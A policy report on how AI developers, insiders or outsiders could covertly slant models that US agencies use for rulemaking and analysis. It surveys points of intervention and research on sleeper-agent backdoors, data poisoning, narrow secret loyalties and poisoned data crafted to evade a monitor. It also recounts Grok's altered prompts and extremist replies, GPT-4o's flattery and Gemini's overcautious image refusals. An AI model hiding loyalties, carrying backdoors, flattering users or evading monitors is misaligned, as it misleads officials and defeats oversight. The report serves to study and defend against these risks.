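# Covert Developer Steering of AI Models Used in Political and Government Decisions

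## What is covert steering, and when does it threaten a public decision?

Covert steering is deliberately changing how an AI model behaves to favour some interest or view, without telling the people who rely on its answers. Advertisers, political movements, foreign states and the companies that make and sell the models might all want to do this. US agencies now use commercial AI to summarise evidence, sort public comments, draft rules and help analyse intelligence. The US government also decides questions on which the AI companies' profits depend.

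### How a model comes to answer as it does

These products run on large language models, which write by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne explain that these models pick up their behaviour from patterns in data, whereas ordinary software follows explicit instructions written by programmers. The developer (the company that trains the model) runs an enormous body of text through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Further training on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers shapes its tone, its apparent opinions and what it refuses to do. The weights then stay fixed and determine how the model responds. An engineer cannot find a line in them that favours one party, so slanted training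 data is harder to trace than a tampered line of code.

A model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. Users seldom see it. ProPublica obtained and analysed one from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which used AI in 2025 to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote it, told the model to label any contract that did not directly support patient care "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. He could have made the same model favour keeping those contracts by rewriting a page of English, without changing the model's weights.

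A buyer commonly uses a model through an API, an interface that lets its software send questions to the provider's computers. The buyer sees the text it sends and the text it gets back. Developers release successive versions of a model, each with its own weights, and the same product name can refer to different versions from one month to the next. The vendor that signs the contract may not be the developer. For example, the Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude through a contract with the software firm Palantir, according to Wall Street Journal reports cited in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

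The same model may also give different answers to the same question, as the lawyer Jordan Ascher points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Because this can happen by chance, a changed answer does not prove that anyone changed the model.

### What counts as covert steering

Under the definition, covert steering is intentional, favours a particular interest or view, and is not disclosed to the people who rely on the answers. Several kinds of bad or slanted output don't meet all three conditions.

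An honest error is not steering, however much harm it does, because nobody intended the result. The DOGE review marked contracts for hospitals' internet service as cancellable, and the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands. ProPublica's experts blamed vague instructions, an old model and software that showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. An error like this and a deliberate slant can produce identical text. The difference is what people at the company knew and intended, and the evidence for that is in their records and messages more than in the output.

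A bias absorbed from training data also falls outside the definition, at least initially. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may well shape a model's output on it. If most of the available writing on AI liability came from technology companies, the output could favor those companies without anyone planning it. A developer who selects the data to produce that bias is steering the model. A developer who notices a convenient bias and leaves it alone is a harder case. Strictly, the developer has changed nothing, so this is not covert steering, but a buyer would want to know about it just as much.

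A developer's policy for its model is not covert steering if the developer discloses it. News networks enforce editorial lines, and viewers who know the line can allow for it. In the same way, a developer may announce that its model will not endorse candidates, or even that it takes the company's side on some issue, and buyers can then discount its answers or choose another model. But the disclosure has to describe the actual change and reach the people affected. A general promise of balance on a website would not disclose an instruction to play down the case for regulating AI companies.

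Most safety refusals are easy to distinguish from covert steering. When a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen under a published policy, the refusal protects the public and the developer hides nothing. But a developer could also use refusals to serve its own interests, through an unpublished rule that makes the model treat criticism of AI developers as a dangerous topic. That rule would be covert steering even if the developer called it a safety measure.

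The hardest case is a change that the government requests. A 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy AI that is "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". People disagree about what those words require, but the order is public. Officials could also make requests quietly. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that officials could have a model ignore every comment on a proposed rule that mentions race or gender. The official who gave the order would know, but the commenters, the colleagues who read the summary and the court that later reviews the rule would not, even though they also rely on the output. This meets the definition, with an official rather than the vendor as the beneficiary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties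 in Government AI* treats this case as the more serious danger because the executive branch both tests the models and holds power over the firms that build them. It therefore calls for an evaluator outside the executive.

### When steering becomes dangerous

A vendor's steering threatens a public decision when the vendor has a stake in the outcome and can change the model's behavior in ways the buyer cannot see.

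AI developers have a stake in many government decisions, and the Foundation for American Innovation lists several. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for the chips on which developers train their models, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security authorisations determine which products agencies may buy. US procurement law has long recognised that a contractor with interests of its own may give biased advice.

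A developer can build a slant into a model during training, so it does not need access to the model after delivery to steer it. If the developer and the vendor are separate companies, either may be able to steer the model, and the one with a stake in the decision may not be the one named on the contract.

Covert steering is harmful mainly because it is concealed. Agencies read submissions from interested companies every day, and discount them because they know who wrote them. But if Vendor A opposes a liability rule and its model summarises the public comments, Vendor A's argument can look like the work of the agency's own staff.

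### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three types of hidden change that make a model serve someone else's aims. Systematic ideological bias appears throughout a model's behaviour, as in a model that consistently favours the Chinese Communist Party. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. A model with a secret loyalty advances one actor's interests whenever it has the chance, without a fixed trigger.

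Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the least worrying of these because it is the easiest to detect. The bias is always present, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions. A backdoor, by contrast, can stay inactive during testing. Secret loyalties worry them most over the long run, since a model with such a loyalty might work out when it is being tested and act normally. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme in this way, but might soon gain them.

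Their ranking holds for broad bias but less well for the kind a vendor would find useful. A company facing a liability rule needs a model biased on one technical question, not one that leans left or right. A standard set of questions about abortion, taxes and immigration would miss that bias. Even testers who ask the right question must decide what a neutral answer looks like, which Banerjee and Aarne concede always involves subjective judgement.

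Most of their report is about outsiders who poison training data, and they consider foreign states the most likely culprits. They also single out company executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as ordinary business. A developer that wants to steer its own model doesn't need to evade filters or hack anyone.

### How far governments already rely on these models

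The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, publishes a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, more than double the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%. The growth rates differ because Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a total of about 2,130. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, which it attributed to fuller reporting of research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department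 and the intelligence agencies.

The spread of ordinary chatbots probably matters more for steering than the number of projects. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Much of the work is routine, such as background research, first drafts of memos, bill summaries, and replies to letters. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public.

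Federal agencies also use AI in rulemaking. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time of the report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

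Defence and intelligence agencies are adopting AI just as quickly. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on its internal AI portal, GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Critics have said that Grok's answers track the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. Within a month, an official reported that GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

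Officials usually answer concerns about covert steering by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, but that person is getting busier. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Federal policy also reserves its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where AI output is the principal basis for a decision. A tool that only advises can escape that label, even though its advice is where a slant would influence the decision. The National Law Review noted that the Environmental Protection Agency does not class its planned tool for finding the substantive material in public comments as high-impact.

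### An agency, a vendor and a liability rule

Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule on when AI developers must pay for harm their models cause, and receives 40,000 comments. That is a large but plausible number. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that six-figure totals are rare, though two recent proposals passed 100,000. The staff use a model from Vendor A to sort the comments, summarise them and draft options for the agency's leaders. Vendor A developed the model, runs it on its own computers, and would have to obey the rule.

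Most of this is plausible. The EPA tells commenters that it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, group their arguments by theme and write summaries, while humans supervise the process and draft the responses. The imaginary agency goes one step further by letting the model draft options, but that is still much less than the Transportation Department had in mind.

Say the model drafts three options for developer liability. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm even if they took care. Under a negligence standard, they pay only if they were careless. Under a safe harbour, they owe nothing if they followed an approved safety standard. Vendor A would like the safe harbour. Its model can favour that option without writing anything false, by listing it first every time, calling it "targeted", and describing what strict liability would cost developers but not what injured people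 would receive. As the Foundation for American Innovation remarks about brainstorming with a chatbot, "one of those options has to appear first", so a staff member who sees the safe harbour at the top of one memo has no reason to suspect anything.

A slanted model could also influence the decision through how it sorts the comments. The EPA advises that one well-supported comment often informs it better than a thousand form letters, so misfiling even a few strong comments could have a large effect. If 300 of the 40,000 comments make a serious case for strict liability, and the model files one in five of those under "general concerns", which nobody plans to review, then 60 strong comments are misfiled. An official who rereads 400 of the 40,000 comments at random would find 0.6 of the misfiled ones on average, and has about a 55% chance of finding none. Even if the official does find one, it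 will look like an ordinary mistake.

Ascher suggests a better check, which is to compare the model's summaries with comments that the agency has independently judged significant. If staff took 100 of the 300 serious comments at random, they could expect to find 20 misfiled, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But they must first find those comments without the model's help, and Ascher worries that an agency may be unable to validate such work without redoing it. If the agency fails to answer significant comments, a court can strike down the rule, which would suit a vendor that wanted no rule at all.

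Normally the draft goes to other offices, to the White House for review and perhaps to congressional staff, and someone there might notice the slant and ask why the memo has so little about injured people. But if those readers also ask Vendor A's model to summarise the memo and list its weaknesses, its answer may have the same slant, and they may mistake it for an independent opinion.

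## Where can a developer change what a deployed model says?

Suppose an analyst at the agency in the liability example types "Summarise the strongest comments on who should pay when an AI model causes harm." Before an answer appears, the question passes through several pieces of software besides the model. Vendor A runs most of them and could change the answer at any of these points, often without changing the model's weights.

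### From the question to the answer

The software starts by joining the question to a system prompt. The agency, an integrator or Vendor A may have written that prompt, and the company that runs the model can add its own instructions before it. A sentence added to either text takes effect with the next question. A few lines of code can also insert "give the costs of compliance first" only when the question mentions liability or comes from one agency's account. The company's edit history, which the analyst can't see, normally shows who changed the text and when. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with altered system prompts, and attribute them to rogue employees or bad updates.

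Forty thousand comments are too much text to give the model with every question, so search software picks out the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the prompt, a step called retrieval. Suppose the software passes on the top 50 passages, and Vendor A adjusts the ranking to slightly favor comments with detailed cost estimates, which companies probably submit more often than injured people do. Some of the best comments for strict liability slip from 40th place to 60th, and the model never receives them. Its summary can then be faithful to the 50 passages and still misrepresent the 40,000 comments. The DOGE contract tool accidentally lost evidence in a similar way when it cut documents short. Footnotes in the answer don't help much, since they list only what the model received. But the agency has all the comments, so it can run a different search program over them and compare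 the results. That check is much weaker when the model searches the open web, because nobody has the full set of pages.

Many services also run filters, which are smaller models or lists of rules that check questions and answers, usually to stop dangerous requests. An input filter can block or reword a question, and an output filter can hold back an answer and have the model try again. The analyst would notice a refusal but not a second attempt. Someone can also tamper with the filter. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues, who needed only 32 poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The filter's general reliability fell so little that testers could miss the change.

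Next, the service chooses a model. One product name often covers several models, with a router sending easy questions to a cheap one and hard questions to an expensive one. Vendor A could keep a slanted model in reserve and send it only the questions about liability. If one question in 2,000 concerned AI liability, a buyer who tested 500 ordinary questions at random would have a 78% chance of never reaching the slanted model. Even accidental changes at this level can last a while. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Users would have less reason to complain about a well-written summary with a slant than about those degraded answers.

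A developer can also change the weights behind a product name while keeping the name the same. Providers change models for safety, to save money or because their infrastructure has changed, often without telling anyone. One common way to save money is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. A developer could introduce a slanted version as one of these routine updates. The switch is quick, but someone has to train and test the new version first, and it usually reaches every customer who uses that name. Buyers can use statistical tests to detect a change in the answers, but not the reason for it.

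Changes made through training take the longest. Fine-tuning, which is further training after the original run, uses a much smaller set of examples. The developer can save the result as an adapter, a small file of extra weights added to the main model, and load it for one customer only. A developer that slants the original training data must wait months for the next model to be trained on it. Every customer then gets the same weights, so the developer can narrow the effect only by tying it to a topic or a trigger.

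| Point of change | Who can make it | How fast it takes effect | How narrowly it can be aimed | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer, vendor, integrator, sometimes the agency | With the next question | One topic, customer or user | Edit history and request logs; the weights stay the same |
| Retrieved sources and their ranking | Whoever runs the search; outsiders who publish pages it collects | Minutes to days | One topic or set of documents | Ranking records; a second search may give different results |
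| Input and output filters | Company that runs the model, or an integrator | At once for a rule, days for a retrained filter | One topic or customer; suits removal better than subtle slant | Visible refusals; silent rewrites appear only in logs |
| Routing | Company that runs the model | At once, if a second model is ready | One topic, customer or share of requests | Routing logs; possible shifts in style or speed |
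| New version, same name | Developer or hosting company | At once, after preparation | Usually every user of that name | A different weight file; statistical change in the answers |
| Further training | Developer, or anyone else with the weights | Hours to weeks | One topic or trigger; one customer through an adapter | Training examples, run records, old and new weights |
| Original training data | Developer; outsiders who publish text | Months | One topic or trigger, rarely one customer | A few documents in an enormous collection |

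The prompt, the search ranking and the router look like the most attractive places to intervene for a vendor worried about one rule. The vendor can change them for one agency during one comment period and then change them back. But each change leaves a fairly readable record inside the company, where an employee or a court could find it. A slant in the weights takes longer to create and is harder to read, and every copy of the model has it. Most published experiments are on the weights, but a vendor wouldn't necessarily start there.

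### What experiments have shown about the weights

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the "sleeper agents" study, which included the experiment already described, where the year given in the prompt triggered security holes. The backdoors survived the kind of safety training that developers use to remove bad behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) recounts that training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Later researchers detected such models with simple measurements of their internal activity, but it is unclear whether this would work on a model trained to evade the measurements.

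Hubinger discussed the study on the podcast AXRP, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). A "model organism" is a model that researchers have made faulty on purpose so they can study the fault. The study therefore gives no evidence that any company has planted a hidden behaviour, but it does show that one can outlast later training.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how much bad data a backdoor needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest had trained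 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

But 250 documents may not be enough to slant a policy summary. Gibberish is easy to learn, and the models were small by current standards. Souly and colleagues got similar results with two other behaviours, switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests, but none of their tests involved a policy preference. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The small number matters most to an outsider, who has to slip documents past the developer, because a developer steering its own model can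 use as many as it likes.

In the liability example, the model fails by overlooking certain comments. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a small model was trained to behave as though it could not see text that carried a particular marker. An auditor who knew the marker could detect this with a few questions, by putting a test fact inside marked text and asking the model about it. Detection was much harder without the marker. In the most carefully concealed version, measurements at every layer of the model recovered the hidden text at rates near chance. The method works only if the unwanted text carries the marker. Vendor A doesn't write the public's comments, but it might run the software that formats them before the model reads them, and could add the marker then.

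Developers screen their training data, but two results from late 2026 show how screening can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers call the setup deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. They also aimed for general misbehaviour rather than loyalty to a company. Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model had been informed exactly how the attack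 worked but still could not filter out the poisoned examples.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a batch of data that is nearly harmless alone can be harmful when mixed with other data. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

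They explain the effect with a simple regression. Let *a* be the share of the German habit that the model attaches to the number task, and *b* the share it attaches to the name Michael. In the 5,000 lists the task and the name always occur together, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to put the habit on *a*. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the habit doesn't show. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name and show no trace of the German instruction, so they push *a* towards zero. Then *b* has to account for the whole habit, and the name becomes a trigger.

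The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. When they mixed in clean examples under an ordinary prompt, the rate of misaligned answers under the cheating prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt did not change. A screener who trained a test model on the suspicious examples alone could therefore judge them harmless.

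Clarke and colleagues tested the effect mainly on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it disappeared when they removed the name from the poisoned lists. The kind of clean data also matters. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), adding clean answers that carried the trigger prompt weakened the backdoor in every setup tested.

Bad training data can change a model internally before it changes the model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. When 5% of the data was incorrect, an internal pattern they had linked to misbehaviour was already active, but the models still scored zero on tests for misaligned behaviour. Misbehaviour appeared only somewhere between 25% and 75% incorrect data. A buyer who can only send questions through an API can't look for that pattern.

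### Loyalties that need no trigger

All the backdoors above depend on something specific in the input, but a secret loyalty might not. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that loyalties could vary separately in how broad a range of circumstances activates them and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do.

Lamerton and Roger built what they call the first narrow secret loyalties into models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They designed the models to encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the users already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 1 in 40 similar conversations that did not, and at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician. On ordinary requests they behaved almost exactly like the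 original models, and most attempts to expose the loyalties by questioning the models failed.

This loyalty still had an activation condition, though it was a situation rather than a password. Training it took a set of about 60,000 conversations, while a comparison model with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply learned its backdoor perfectly within 896 examples. Another AI model, asked to screen the data, gave its highest concern rating to only a handful of sampled conversations, and a good share of those were poisoned. Such screening would help a developer catch an intruder, but it would be little use to a buyer if the developer had written the poisoned conversations itself, because the developer would also run the screening.

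Nobody has publicly demonstrated the broad kind, in which a model judges for itself when its maker's interests are at stake and works out how to serve them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods could produce such a model. A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that subtly favouring someone is far from reasoning strategically on their behalf, and that training a model to reason this way may take substantially more data. Some simple intermediate cases appear in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that includes small models with a hidden preference for a soft-drink brand. Its creator says some of these preferences become active whenever a relevant topic comes up.

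Vendor A would need only a lasting preference on one subject, not a strategic loyalty, and the subject itself can serve as the trigger. A model that described strict liability slightly unfavourably whenever it came up would be enough. Such a model seems much closer to the soft-drink models than to a scheming agent, and the preference requires less of the model than a strategic loyalty does. No experiment described here has tested such a preference in policy summaries, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

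### When the company did not decide it

If the slant in the summaries were discovered, Vendor A might truthfully say that nobody in charge had ordered it. Individual employees and outsiders can change what the model says at many of the same points as the company. An engineer with permission to edit the system prompt can do so alone. Someone who files a comment can hide instructions to the model in the text, an attack known as prompt injection, without any access to Vendor A's systems.

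Outsiders can also tamper with the training data, because developers collect so much of it from the public web. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray" because the attacker can't tell whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. If a developer trains on user ratings, an attacker might also shape the model by coaxing it into slanted answers and rating them highly.

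Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply this data, and that an attacker could plant people among them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check it less carefully than web text. An insider who can examine the filters can write examples that pass them, and the Claude experiment with the monitor gives some idea of how much that access helps.

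An intruder could also alter the finished weights. Crude edits are easy to find. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's predictions suddenly worse than those of copies saved during training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real file with it. The developer can catch this with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, as long as the developer recorded the right code beforehand and the attacker couldn't alter the record. Banerjee and Aarne add that a misaligned AI agent with access to the training systems might one day tamper with its successor, though they thought the models of the time probably couldn't.

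The analyst would see the same slanted sentence in every case, so finding out who was responsible again depends on the company's records. A decision by management would normally leave instructions and test results, and several people would know about it. A lone employee might leave an unexplained login or a change that nobody reviewed. Poisoned web pages might still be in the stored training data, along with their addresses. But a careful insider can imitate any of these patterns, and an executive may be able to have the records changed. The law is also unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model.

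An attack by an outsider still counts as covert steering, but the developer is a victim as long as it doesn't know about the attack. If the developer finds the tampering, sees that the slant favours its own position on the liability rule and leaves it in place, it is acting much like the developer who notices a convenient bias and says nothing.

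## When have developers changed a model's political answers after release?

Most of the known cases happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok and owns the social network X. Grok answers questions publicly on X, so users can compare its replies and notice sudden changes. Google and OpenAI have each released a model with a slant they say they did not intend, then withdrawn it. Models from several developers are also more willing to criticise free governments than repressive ones, though nobody has established whether anyone chose this.

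### Grok and the critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025

In early 2025, Grok was naming Musk and President Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. Those answers quickly became milder in February, after someone at xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. Musk was working for the Trump administration at the time.

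Users got Grok to display the line and posted it on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had pushed the change without approval. xAI removed the line and said the employee had come from OpenAI. The public has only xAI's word that the employee acted alone. The change was covert steering regardless of who ordered it, because it was deliberate, undisclosed and favourable to the company's owner.

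Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's replies to the same questions stayed soft, and it became more cautious about climate change and about Trump's approach to democracy. In tests that April it still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using further training or otherwise adjusting the output. When someone asked for more openness about these other controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point". An ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect, and the cause remains unknown.

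### "White genocide" replies, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, another had asked about a baseball player's salary, and a third had posted a picture of a dog. If users complained that the reply was off-topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again.

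Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo reproduced it. It lasted several hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Late the next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The person had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. A later section discusses how reliable the published prompts are.

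xAI did not name the person, publish the text of the change or explain how it got past review, as VentureBeat noted. Suspicion fell on Musk, who often posts similar claims about South Africa and posted several more just after the incident, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. His posts show that he shared the view but not that he ordered the change.

Grok's own explanations are not reliable evidence of its instructions. When CNBC asked whether it had been instructed to promote the idea, its reply said no, but replies to other users said it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what was presented as its temporary prompt, which included advice to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". A language model can invent such a text, although xAI's statement supports the gist of this one.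 The Decoder suggests that the same advice might explain why Grok's replies also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll that week. By 19 May xAI had not said whether the two were connected. X appears to have deleted many of the replies, so part of the evidence is no longer available to outsiders.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July 2025 xAI edited Grok's instructions again, adding a line to the published prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories about Jewish people and called itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed at once, because Grok was posting these replies under their own posts. xAI deleted many of them and removed the "politically incorrect" line that day.

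xAI apologised on 12 July. It said an update to the software around the model had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The instructions were for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, which xAI said had led it to copy the views of extremist users. The company said the underlying model was not at fault.

Grok's published prompt included instructions to be blunter, so that change was clearly deliberate. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler, which embarrassed the company worldwide. The antisemitism therefore looks like an unintended result of the change. A vendor that pushes a model slightly in one direction can't be sure how far it will move, which is one practical reason to leave the model alone or take the time to test the change first.

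### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

Later that week xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. In another run, Grok instead looked for its own earlier posts on the subject, found none, read 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the searches for Musk's posts more revealing than Grok's antisemitic posts.

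Willison doubted that Grok had been instructed to follow Musk, because Grok would readily repeat its system prompt and he found no such instruction there. According to users discussing the matter in *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, the prompt did tell Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions and to assume that opinions in the media are biased. Willison guessed that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model inferred that it should check Musk's because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI soon gave much the same explanation. Willison recorded that it also added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

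If that account is right, a model favoured its owner's opinions without anyone telling it to. Outsiders who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that xAI was steering it. They found out more because the product showed its searches. Most tools that summarise documents for an agency would not need to search for Musk.

### Google's images and OpenAI's flattery

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's Founding Fathers as Black women and Nazi soldiers as racially diverse, and it refused to create images of white people. Users posted the pictures, and about three weeks after the feature's launch Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, had failed to exempt requests where a range made no sense, and had also made the model far too cautious. It brought back images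 of people that August with a new model. Google did not publish the instructions or training choices behind the mistake, so outsiders never learned which contributed most.

Google meant to influence whom the pictures showed, and users did not know about it. In that respect the case resembles covert steering. But Google did not intend the plainly absurd results. The slant was in the product from launch, and the change after release corrected it.

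On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, more flattering. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It explained that its changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

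OpenAI's update changed the model's weights and reached hundreds of millions of people within days. It had no political aim and didn't favour OpenAI's position on anything. But a flattering model can still distort an official's work by calling a draft excellent when asked to criticise it. OpenAI never established how many decisions the flattery affected, and it's hard to see how it could have.

*AI Transparency*, by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, cites an exchange about OpenAI as a sign that executives deliberately bias their models. It recounts that critics accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate tariffs in April 2025. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should bias the model towards better policies, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The reply reads like a joke, and the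 paper does not connect it to any change in ChatGPT's answers.

### Censorship that nobody may have ordered

Some political slants are present from a model's first release. Since 2023, Chinese law has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Users have seen it erase partly written answers on forbidden subjects, which suggests an output filter. Versions that people download and run themselves avoid some of the same subjects, so training must play a part too. The censorship is deliberate and the law behind it is public, but users in other countries may not realise that the law shapes the answers they get.

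The reason American models are also lenient toward repressive governments is much less clear. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded to review its content decisions, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model for material such as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. The Board repeated every question five times and collected 13,524 answers, some of them to other questions about opinions and violence.

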